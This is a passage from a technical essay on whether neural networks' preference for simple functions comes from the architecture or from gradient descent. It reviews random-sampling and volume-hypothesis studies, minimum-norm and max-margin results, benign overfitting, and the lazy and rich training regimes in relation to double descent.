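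## Whether the preference for simple functions is built into the architecture

The second premise of the argument from size, that training selects by simplicity, might still help explain double descent even if extra computation does little to explain it. The preference for simple functions could come from gradient descent. It could also come from the architecture, in which so many parameter settings may produce simple functions that almost any way of finding a fit would tend to return one. Researchers can test this second idea by drawing the parameters at random instead of using gradient descent.

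### From parameters to functions

The parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter setting, gives some functions far more settings than others.

A single unit with two binary inputs is small enough to work through in full. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds an offset, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If each weight is −1 or 1 and the offset is −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, the unit has 16 possible settings. There are also 16 possible functions of two binary inputs, but some functions are produced by more settings than others.

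| Function | Settings that compute it | Probability of a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 4 | 25% |
| Always 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Eight others, such as "both inputs are 1" | 1 each | 6.25% each |
| "Exactly one input is 1" and its opposite | 0 | 0 |
| Copying or inverting one of the inputs (four functions) | 0 | 0 |

Drawing a setting at random therefore gives every function f a probability P(f), before anyone has looked at any data. Training examples then remove the functions that get them wrong. Suppose the unit must output 0 when both inputs are 0 and also when both are 1. Six of the 16 settings do so, and four of those six compute "always 0", so a random draw among the fits gives the constant function two times in three. In general,

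P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for every f that fits the training set S, where P(S) is the total probability of all the fits. The data decide which functions remain, and the map decides how much weight each of them gets. Copying the first input is about as simple as a function can be, yet no setting in this example does it. A map can favour simple functions on the whole and still miss particular ones.

### Random networks with seven inputs

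Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, carried out the same exercise on real networks. Theirs had seven yes/no inputs, one yes/no output and ten layers of 40 units, which is enough to compute any of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew the parameters 100 million times from a normal distribution and calculated the Lempel–Ziv complexity K(f) of each resulting function. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, in line with the bound

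P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants. Mingard and colleagues credit this finding to Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, who reported it in 2019 for networks of ReLU units, the kind that replace negative sums with zero. In those networks it hardly mattered which distribution the parameters came from.

With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability. But each extra bit also roughly doubles the number of functions, and the two effects nearly cancelled in the networks with the usual scale of random weights. Such a network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. This preference is weaker than the phrase "biased towards simple functions" suggests, but a uniform draw over functions would almost never give a simple one.

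The training data then reduce the weight of functions that make errors. Averaged over training sets of m examples, a function's weight is roughly proportional to P(f)(1 − ε)ᵐ, where ε is the share of all inputs that it gets wrong. For 64 examples, the second factor is about 0.001 for a function with 10% errors and about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for one with 50%. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues multiplied this factor by the probabilities from their random draws. The product predicted fairly well the complexity of the functions that networks learned through a variant of SGD, even though the calculation does not involve gradient descent.

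### A bound that almost any distribution satisfies

The exponential bound has a theoretical justification from the study of Kolmogorov complexity, but a sceptic can object that it is nearly trivial. Suppose we have a short program that calculates P(f) for every function. We can then build a code that gives likely functions short names, of about −log₂ P(f) bits each. Since such a name, together with the program, specifies f, we get K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c, where K is now the true Kolmogorov complexity and c is the length of the program and decoder. Rearranged, this is

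P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

The same steps work for any distribution that is easy to describe. A uniform draw over the 2¹²⁸ functions satisfies the bound, because no function needs much more than 128 bits. A distribution that puts all its weight on complicated functions also satisfies it. The bound excludes only a high probability for any single complicated function. It is also almost useless for comparing networks of different sizes, because specifying a width of 4,000 takes only a few more bits than specifying a width of 40, so c hardly changes.

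The evidence for the preference comes from measurements. The probabilities with which random networks produced different functions came close to following the bound, while a uniform draw stays under it without favouring simple functions. A learner that picks uniformly among the functions that fit 64 of the 128 inputs does no better than chance on the other 64, whereas the trained networks did much better than chance when the true function was simple. The preference is therefore a fact about particular architectures, and someone has to measure it for each one. Measuring it for functions much rarer than one in 100 million is hard, because 100 million draws cannot count them directly.

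### Weakening the preference

Mingard and colleagues point out that in earlier work of this kind, researchers could not change the preference much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their good performance. Mingard and colleagues changed it by using units with an S-shaped response (tanh) and increasing the spread σ of the random weights. When σ is large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs, which physicists call the chaotic regime.

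Raising σ from 1 to 8 left the architecture unchanged but made random networks more likely to compute complicated functions. After training on 64 inputs, the σ = 8 networks had much higher test error on simple targets. They usually learned functions more complicated than the target, while the σ = 1 networks usually learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complicated targets. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at σ = 8 the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this preference was too weak to outweigh the far greater number of complicated functions.

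They also ran a version in which they discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity. When they chose uniformly among the functions that fit the training data, test error rose steadily as they raised the limit beyond the target's complexity. For the σ = 1 networks, it barely changed. A strong preference for simplicity can therefore explain why a larger search space does no harm, which is what puzzled classical statisticians, but not why a larger space should help.

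On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger σ and more layers each raised the test error. Mingard and colleagues found that raising σ from 1 to 2 in random ten-layer networks also increased the density of decision boundaries, measured on MNIST images. This fits the account, but σ also sets the scale of the initial weights for gradient descent, and that scale matters for a different reason.

### The volume hypothesis and guess-and-check

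The volume hypothesis, a more direct form of the architectural explanation, states that most of the parameter settings that fit the training data, measured by volume, also generalise well, so a training method needs no special bias towards such settings to find one. Huang, Emam and colleagues gave an early version in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free ones, and every method produced a network that generalised far better than a linear model. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks with several gradient-free methods, which reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples.

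The purest of these methods is guess-and-check:

1. Draw every parameter at random from a chosen distribution.
2. Run the network on the training examples.
3. Discard it if it gets any of them wrong, and keep it otherwise.
4. Repeat until there are enough networks to average their test accuracy.

The share of draws that pass step 3 estimates P(S), the volume of all the fits. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. A random labelling with two classes is right once in 65,536 tries for 16 examples and once in about four billion for 32. Thirty examples with ten classes would take around 10³⁰ tries.

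Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the apparent tie between SGD and guess-and-check to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights of a layer by ten multiplies the outputs by ten but doesn't change the predicted classes, so the scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check. It does affect SGD, because large weights give large outputs. As soon as the network classifies every training example correctly, its loss is close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes, which in effect stops training early. With the usual loss for two classes, the gradient with respect to the output is about 6,000 times smaller for an example that the network gets right by a margin of 10 than for one with a margin of 1.

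With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from these weights averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With a standard starting scale, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but further training almost always improved their test accuracy. So the best-generalising fits take up a small part of the volume in this setting, and the strong form of the volume hypothesis fails.

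The result also makes the image experiments with σ harder to interpret. Peleg and Hein changed only the scale of a ReLU network, which does not change the probabilities of functions, yet test accuracy changed by almost 13 points. Part of the damage that Mingard and colleagues saw at large σ may therefore come from gradient descent stopping early. Their experiments with seven inputs are less open to this doubt, because there they could compare the outcome with a prediction from random draws.

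### Width with and without gradient descent

The experiment that varied the width matters more for the argument from size. Peleg and Hein narrowed LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits, to as little as a sixth of its original width, and narrowed its fully connected layers even further. They ran similar experiments on a plain fully connected network and a small ResNet, using pairs of classes such as 0 against 7 and birds against ships.

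SGD generalised better in every case as the networks widened. Guess-and-check generalised about equally well at all widths, apart from a slight improvement on CIFAR-10 among the narrowest versions of LeNet. P(S), the probability of fitting the training data by luck, also stayed the same. These results agree with a bound that Mingard and colleagues use, P(S) ≲ e^(−mε), where ε is the test error after m examples. The bound suggests that an architecture with a better bias towards the data should be more likely to fit them by luck. If width improved the architectural preference in a way suited to these images, we would expect random fits to become both more common and more accurate, but neither changed much.

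Chiang and colleagues concluded that widening a network enlarges the volume of good solutions. They compared random fits with the same loss, after removing the effect of scale by dividing each network's outputs by the product of its layers' weight sizes. Peleg and Hein object that this product is only loosely related to the function, and that the mismatch varies with width. They divided instead by the steepest slope of the output that they found at any training or test image. Among random fits with equal loss by this measure, the wider networks did worse. The conclusion is unreliable because it reverses with the choice of divisor. Plain average accuracy avoids this problem.

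Another of their results bears on premise 3, that a larger space contains fits at least as simple as those in a smaller one. They trained the narrowest network on 400 images instead of a few dozen. It still fitted them all, and it did much better on new images. So a good set of weights existed for the narrow network, but SGD did not find it with the smaller training set. At least here, the extra width did not help by adding a good function that the narrow network could not represent.

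Depth had the opposite effect. Adding layers made random fits worse and rarer, and SGD's results either worsened too or stayed level. Because the two methods' results changed roughly together, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and with enough data it plainly is not.

### Estimating the volume without drawing every fit

Guess-and-check cannot handle many more than 32 examples, but density-of-states methods from statistical physics can. They estimate the volume of parameter settings with each combination of training and test performance, including combinations too rare to find by random draws. Physicists call the logarithm of such a volume an entropy.

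*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied the idea to a small network that classified points on spirals. The typical fits had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to more tasks, using techniques from molecular simulation. The most common networks with low training loss often generalised at least as well as those from a well-tuned optimiser. These results seem to support the volume hypothesis strongly, although in one case the advantage disappeared once the networks were wide enough. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), also describes the advantage as larger in narrower networks.

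This doesn't clearly show that random fits get worse as width increases. The advantage is a difference between two methods, so it would also disappear if the optimiser improved while random fits stayed the same, as in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the contradiction came from the amount of data, because Peleg and Hein had used very small training sets and Yang and colleagues larger ones. They studied networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, with 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, estimates g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that get A training images and Q test images right:

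1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few weights at random and work out the new pair (A′, Q′).
3. Move to the new weights with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise stay.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor, at first about 2.718, and add one to a count of visits to it.
5. Once all pairs have had roughly equal numbers of visits, replace the factor with its square root, clear the counts and carry on, until the factor is almost exactly 1.

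Step 4 raises the estimate of how common each visited pair is, and step 3 then makes the walk less likely to return to that pair. If a thousand times as many settings give 60% accuracy as give 70%, the walk eventually accepts a move from 70% to 60% only about once in a thousand proposals. Visits can even out only when the estimates have the right proportions. The value of Q with the largest g among perfect fits is then the accuracy that guess-and-check would almost certainly produce. The longest run took 645 hours.

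The results below are test accuracies in per cent. "Wider" means that one hidden layer has 128 units instead of 64, which doubles the number of parameters to about 152,000. Plain gradient descent uses all the training images at each step.

| Training images | Random fits, base | Random fits, wider | Gradient descent, base | Gradient descent, wider | SGD, base | SGD, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
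| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 | 30.9 | 58.7 | 59.5 | 55.9 | 58.0 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 | 68.7 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 78.3 | 83.6 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 81.7 | 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 30 | 31.7 | 33.4 | 58.8 | 61.2 | 56.3 | 59.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 69.4 | 76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 76.4 | 79.6 | 75.7 | 79.8 |

In the base network on MNIST, gradient descent's lead over random fits shrinks from 30.2 points with 30 training images to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They also find that test accuracy varies less between fits as the training set grows.

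Going from 30 to 300 images reduced gradient descent's lead over random fits in all 12 of their comparisons, which include a deeper network, but from 300 to 600 the lead grew again in four of them. The trend also depends on measuring the lead in percentage points, which have less room to differ when both methods do well. On MNIST, random fits in the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the lead grew. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The amount of data therefore probably explains part of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues, but these results don't show random fits catching up with gradient descent.

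Doubling the width of one layer raised the accuracy of random fits by about two points on MNIST and by less on Fashion-MNIST, where it fell by 0.1 points with 300 images. Pakman and colleagues describe the increase as consistent, overlooking that exception. Random fits gained more than plain gradient descent on MNIST, but SGD gained more than random fits in five of the six comparisons. Only one layer was widened, and the accuracy of gradient descent and SGD often varied between runs by more than these differences. The results are some evidence that the architectural preference can improve a little with width, contrary to what Peleg and Hein found.

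### Theory of typical fits

Why would random fits not get worse as a network grows? Pakman and colleagues summarise an answer from Berchenko and from Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, both published in 2024. Let p be the probability that a single random draw computes the true function. Guess-and-check needs at most about 1/p draws on average, because the true function always passes the check. It therefore behaves as if it were choosing from a class of only 1/p functions, and classical theory for finite classes then asks for roughly

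(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples to reach a test error below ε with probability 1 − δ. With p = 2⁻⁴⁰, an error of 5% and 99% confidence, this comes to about 650 examples.

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so size matters only through p. In the toy network made of bits, a rule that fixes 40 bits has p = 2⁻⁴⁰ however long the string is, so lengthening it neither helps nor hurts. This is close to the flat lines that Peleg and Hein measured. Buzaglo and colleagues consider true functions that a narrow network can compute. A wider network can compute them too, but its spare units have to stay inactive or cancel one another, which may make p smaller.

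The same reasoning led Pakman and colleagues to treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias instead of an independent explanation. The architecture fixes the probability of each function, but whether a fit generalises well depends on the true function, which is not a property of the network. Generalising fits therefore fill a large volume when the architecture favours the true function.

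Greater width can also make generalisation worse. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, a 2025 theoretical study by Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, covers matrix factorisation, in which the learner represents a grid of numbers as a product of matrices. They prove that guess-and-check generalises worse as the width increases and better as the depth increases. To their knowledge, this is the first standard case in which guess-and-check is provably worse than gradient descent.

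A two-by-two grid illustrates this. Its first row is 1 and 2, and its second row is 2 and a missing entry. The grid is modelled as a product of random matrices, and the width is the inner dimension of that product. If the width is 1, the grid is a column times a row, so the second row must be a multiple of the first and the missing entry must be 4. If the width is very large, each entry is a sum of many independent random terms. The entries then behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, so knowing three of them gives no information about the fourth. Greater depth has the opposite effect, because multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the rest, which brings the product closer to a single column times a row.

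Experiments on image networks do not show the same pattern. Depth made random fits worse in Peleg and Hein's work and had mixed effects in that of Pakman and colleagues, although it helped in Zhang's experiments on spirals. Width did not do the harm that the theorem describes. Matrix factorisation is a test case in which a simple solution is one with few independent rows, and that kind of simplicity may not suit photographs. Still, the theorem refutes any general claim that wider architectures have a stronger built-in preference for simple solutions.

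### Consequences for the second premise

At a fixed network size, there is good evidence that the preference for simple functions (premise 2) comes partly from the architecture. Random fits to 600 MNIST images, found without gradients, classified 75% of new digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Mingard and colleagues cite further evidence from larger datasets. A 2021 study by Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis compared the probability that SGD ends at a given function with the probability that a random fit produces it. The two were close for several kinds of network, on images of digits and clothing and on film reviews. But the researchers estimated the random-fit probability from the theory of infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein object that such an approximation does not apply to practical networks.

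Mingard and colleagues distinguish why networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others, and they claim to address only the first question. The improvement from a narrow network to a wide one belongs to the second, since both generalise. An architecture could supply most of the preference for simple functions at every width and still contribute almost nothing to the difference between widths. That seems the most natural reading of Peleg and Hein's results, and the small gains that Pakman and colleagues found do not change it much. If larger networks are "more simplicity-biased", as Hubinger put it, there is little evidence so far that the parameter-function map accounts for much of the increase.

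This evidence is limited. The studies compared the test accuracy of random fits at different widths, and mostly did not measure how simple the fits were. The training sets were also tiny, with at most 32 images for guess-and-check and 600 for the binary networks, compared with 50,000 in the full CIFAR-10. Even Peleg and Hein's narrowest network could fit any labelling of their training images, so the experiments begin well past the interpolation threshold and do not cover the region where double descent is steepest.

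A binary weight of −1 or 1 cannot shrink towards zero, so the network can only switch off a spare unit by cancelling it against another. Gradient descent also cannot take small steps between two values, so Pakman and colleagues had to use a version adapted to binary weights. Gradient descent's lead over random fits could therefore be larger or smaller in an ordinary network with continuous weights. Nobody has estimated the density of states for a network and dataset as large as those on which Nakkiran and colleagues observed double descent.

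## Whether gradient descent supplies the preference

In Peleg and Hein's experiments, wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but width hardly mattered when networks were sampled at random until one fit the training data. Most of the benefit of width must therefore have come through gradient descent. Gradient descent only lowers the loss, which does not measure simplicity, but when many parameter settings have zero loss, the one it reaches depends on its path from the starting point. For linear models, we can calculate exactly where that path ends.

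### The smallest exact fit in linear regression

A linear regression predicts each answer as a weighted sum of p features, with a list of coefficients β. If there are more features than training examples, infinitely many choices of β fit the examples exactly. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give a short proof that gradient descent from zero picks the minimum-norm solution. Each step is

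β ← β + t Xᵀ(y − Xβ)

where t is the step size, the rows of X are the training inputs, and y − Xβ lists the current errors. Multiplying the errors by Xᵀ adds up the training inputs, each weighted by its error. So if β starts at zero, it is always a weighted sum of training inputs. Only one exact fit has this form. Any other exact fit differs from it by a vector that leaves every training prediction unchanged, and such a vector is at right angles to all the training inputs. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding it can only make β longer.

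If the only training example has features 1 and 2 and the answer 5, every pair of coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 5 fits it. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves in the direction (1, 2) and stops at β = (1, 2), whose sum of squares is 5. The pair (5, 0) also fits, but its sum of squares is 25. If training starts at (3, 0) instead, it ends at (3.4, 0.8), with a sum of squares of 12.2, because no update can remove the part of the starting point at right angles to (1, 2). The preference for small coefficients therefore depends on the starting point as well as on gradient descent.

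Extra features allow a smaller solution because the same prediction can be spread over more coefficients. If all p features equal 1 and the answer is 1, each coefficient in the smallest solution is 1/p, and the sum of squares is 1/p. If "simple" means "small norm", linear regression satisfies two premises of the argument from size exactly: training selects the simplest fit, and a larger space contains one at least as simple. The premise that simpler fits predict better is less certain.

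### How the peak and the second descent arise

Hastie and colleagues calculated the test error when the number of features p and the number of examples n are both large, with a ratio γ = p/n. In their simplest case the features are independent and vary equally, the true coefficients have a sum of squares r², and the noise in the answers has variance σ². The error, not counting the noise in the new answers themselves, approaches

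σ²γ / (1 − γ) when γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ² / (γ − 1) when γ > 1

The terms with σ² come from fitting noise. The term with r² is signal that the model misses, because n examples reveal only n of the p directions in which the true coefficients could point. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Features per example (γ) | Error from noise | Error from missed signal | Total error | Sum of squared coefficients |
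|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 | 14.00 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.45 | 10.45 | 14.55 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.50 | 4.61 | 0.61 |

The peak at γ = 1 comes from directions in which the training inputs barely vary. The smallest singular value of X measures the variation in the direction where they vary least. If it is 0.01, fitting noise of size 1 in that direction takes a coefficient of 100, which ruins predictions on new inputs. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves that adding features never raises this value before the threshold and never lowers it afterwards. A similar explanation may hold for neural networks. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) traces their peak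 to the curvature of the loss, whose smallest non-zero value vanishes at the threshold. But *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that a rigorous description exists only for linear regression, random features and kernel methods.

Beyond γ ≈ 1.8 the total error rises again, even though the coefficients keep shrinking. Here the simpler fit, measured by norm, predicts worse, and the best model has few features. The case is a little artificial, because each added feature accounts for part of a fixed amount of signal.

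Hastie and colleagues found the pattern familiar from neural networks in a different case, where each feature is a noisy reading of a few hidden quantities that determine the answer. Each new feature then adds information about those quantities. For natural choices of the settings, the error falls steadily past the threshold and is lowest when the number of features is unlimited. A small norm helps with such data because the signal lies in the directions in which the inputs vary most, and the minimum-norm solution fits those directions most easily.

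Whether an explicit penalty on large coefficients helps also depends on the data. When the features vary equally, a well-chosen penalty beats the minimum-norm solution at every γ. When the features depend on hidden quantities and there are a great many of them, the best penalty shrinks to zero, so gradient descent does as well without one.

### When fitting noise does no harm

A minimum-norm solution that fits noisy answers exactly has absorbed all their noise. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it can still predict almost as well as the best possible linear rule. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along separate directions, from strongest to weakest. For each k, define

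rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

Both are ways of counting the directions left after removing the k strongest. If m equal directions are left, both equal m. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a fixed multiple of n. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, the noise adds

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the expected error. Fitting the noise is harmless when both fractions are small and r₀/n is small too, so that the fit does not distort the signal.

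Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1, and a million directions with variance 0.00001. Then k* = 10 and R₁₀ = 1,000,000, so the noise adds about 1% of its own variance to the error, again up to a constant. The ratio r₀/n is 0.02, which is also small. With only 1,500 weak directions, n/R₁₀ would be 0.67 and the noise would increase the error substantially. With a million directions of variance 0.01, r₀/n would be about 10, and the weak directions together could swamp the signal.

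The weak directions make the noise harmless because each holds a small share of it, and new inputs barely vary along any of them. There must be far more such directions than examples, so overparameterisation is necessary here. This benefit of size needs no slow algorithm, so it could apply to the random-feature models of double descent. It also doesn't need a short description, since the fitted coefficients still encode the noise in every training answer, which takes many bits.

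The conditions under which fitting noise is harmless can be narrow. In an infinite-dimensional space where λₖ = 1 / (k^α (ln(k + 1))^β), α must be exactly 1 and β must be greater than 1. Bartlett and colleagues found that fitting noise is harmless in a much wider range of cases when the dimension is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) considers other measures of the size of the coefficients, and finds that the effect of fitting noise can differ greatly between normally distributed inputs and others.

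### The widest margin in classification

Networks that sort inputs into classes usually train on a loss that never reaches zero. However confident a correct answer is, larger weights lower the loss further, so the weights grow without limit and there is no minimum-norm solution to reach. The direction of the weights still settles down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear classifier can separate two classes perfectly, gradient descent turns it towards the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose nearest training example is as far away as possible. After t steps the weights are

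w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder

where ŵ is the smallest set of weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded, so its share of the weights shrinks to nothing.

An example with score m contributes to the gradient in proportion to about e^(−m), so an example with a score of 10 contributes about 7.4 times as much as one with a score of 12. When the weights double, the scores become 20 and 24 and the ratio rises to about 55. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient, which pushes the boundary away from them.

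Unlike in regression, the starting point does not affect the final direction of the weights. But convergence is extremely slow, with the distance from the maximum-margin direction falling only as 1/log t. Between 1,000 steps and a million, that distance only about halves, while the loss falls by a factor of about 1,000. Soudry and colleagues offer this slow convergence as a reason why training past zero error can still improve a classifier. A real training run may also stop long before its starting point ceases to matter, as happened when Peleg and Hein started SGD from very large weights.

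Adding features can only reduce the size of ŵ, which widens the margin, but the extra features also lengthen the inputs, so test error need not fall. Other optimisers can have other preferences. Soudry and colleagues give the example of Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. For deep networks, *Position* (2026) cites Lyu and Li, who in 2020 extended the theorem to networks where multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. They also observed margins growing after the networks had fitted MNIST and CIFAR images.

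### Wide networks with fixed or learned features

The linear results apply to a real network only if it behaves like a linear model during training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe when this happens. If the parameters θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, the network's output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

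The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much a small change in each parameter would change the output for input x at the start of training. In the lazy regime, these numbers act as fixed features, so training amounts to linear regression on them. The neural tangent kernel, ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), measures how similar two inputs are in terms of these features. In the rich regime, the hidden layers change during training and the network learns its own features.

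The scale of the output layer determines which of the two regimes a network approaches as its width increases. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of N hidden units and divides the sum by a scale factor, and training has to change the result by 1. If the factor is √N, as in the usual scaling, each unit needs to change by only 1/√N when all the units move together. That is 0.01 for 10,000 units, and it falls to zero at infinite width. If the factor is N instead, each unit has to change by 1 at any width.

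Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment by Chizat and others that shows the difference at a fixed width. A network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When its output was multiplied by 0.1, the units' weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When its output was multiplied by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved. So gradient descent on the same architecture may or may not find something like the smaller network's solution, depending on this multiplier.

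Learned features can also generalise where fixed ones do not. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), networks learned to report whether exactly one of two conditions held, with one region of the inputs missing from training. Rich networks answered correctly in the missing region, but lazy ones did not. A rich network with 100 units found the same low-dimensional summary of the input as one with four, so the extra width did not lead to a simpler solution here. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports that lazy networks needed far more training data than rich ones to judge whether two symbols are the same.

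Mingard and colleagues draw a different lesson from the lazy limit. Kernel methods derived from infinitely wide networks often generalise nearly as well as the trained networks, though they do not use SGD. Changing the batch size in SGD shifts accuracy by up to five percentage points, which matters in practice but is small next to the gap between a trained network and guessing. They conclude that the main reason networks generalise is not a special property of SGD. This seems right about SGD's randomness, but it is less clear that the evidence rules out plain gradient descent, because exact kernel regression returns a minimum-norm solution, as gradient descent does. The architecture fixes the features, and the minimum-norm rule selects among the solutions that fit the data.

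### Test error in the two regimes

In both regimes, test error should level off as networks widen. In the lazy regime it should approach the error of regression with the fixed kernel, and in the rich regime the error of an infinitely wide network that learns features. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) found that test error fell with width in both regimes when the output scale was adjusted to keep the regime the same. Much of this fall came from smaller random differences between networks, which requires no stronger preference for simplicity.

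If the output scale stays fixed instead, widening a network gradually moves it from the rich regime to the lazy one. Its test error then changes because of both the added width and the shift in regime, and in tasks where learned features matter, the shift can counteract the effect of the added width. A curve of test error against width therefore partly reflects how the experimenter scaled the network.

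Wider networks usually do better under the scaling that preserves feature learning. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) compared networks of different widths on ImageNet and on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their losses followed the same curve up to a point in training that depended on width, after which the narrower networks fell behind. The widest networks behaved much alike throughout. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) also found that wider networks did better during training, and that networks that learned features more strongly reached their wide-network behaviour at smaller widths. These results suggest that narrow networks are imperfect versions of wide ones, but they do not suggest that the preference of gradient descent keeps getting stronger with width.

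### How much training forgets its starting point

In a network with more than one layer, gradient descent does not always find the fit with the smallest weights, even in very simple cases. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with two parameters, a and b, that outputs a × b × x. With very small steps, gradient descent never changes a² − b². If the correct product is 1 and training starts at a = 3 and b = 0, it ends with a² + b² ≈ 9.2, although a = b = 1 would give 2. Weight decay shrinks a² − b² exponentially, which leads towards the smaller solution.

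Das and colleagues then tested real networks on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the random starting weights of a nine-layer ResNet by 25 different scales, from 0.1 to 2.5, and measured how far the average test accuracy varied. Each network trained for 300 epochs at a low learning rate. The results for batches of 128 images show how much the rest of the training recipe mattered:

| Training recipe | Range of test accuracy across starting scales (percentage points) |
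|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 10 times higher | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 100 times higher | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 10 times higher, strong weight decay | 0.3 |
| Adam, low learning rate | 4.3 |
| Well-tuned standard SGD recipe | 0.0 |

With plain SGD at the low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6%, though every network had fitted at least 99.5% of the training images. Extending training to 5,000 epochs made almost no difference. Das and colleagues explain this with a measure of SGD's accumulated randomness, the sum of the squared learning rates divided by the batch size, which rose only from about 0.0007 to 0.012 over the longer run. For weight decay, the corresponding measure is its strength times the sum of the learning rates. Raising this from 0.94 to 4.7 cut the range in test accuracy from 17.4 points to less than one.

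The standard recipe also had the highest test accuracy, 94.2%. Das and colleagues conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training rather than from the random initial network. Their experiment is good evidence that the recipe matters, but weaker evidence about simplicity, which they did not measure. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output to a standard size. Making the weights before it 25 times larger leaves the function the same, but each SGD step then changes their direction about 625 times less. Part of the apparent memory may therefore be very slow learning, which 17 times more epochs would not make up for.

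Even the worst of these networks classified new images far better than the 10% expected from guessing. A poor recipe therefore did not eliminate generalisation, which fits Mingard and colleagues' distinction between why networks generalise and why some do so better than others. Das and colleagues varied depth but not width. At batches of 128, SGD's range was 24.2 points for a 56-layer network and 20.4 for a 110-layer one, but the deeper networks increasingly failed to fit the training data when the starting weights were large. The smaller ranges are therefore not evidence that larger networks depend less on their starting point.

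### The order in which patterns are learned

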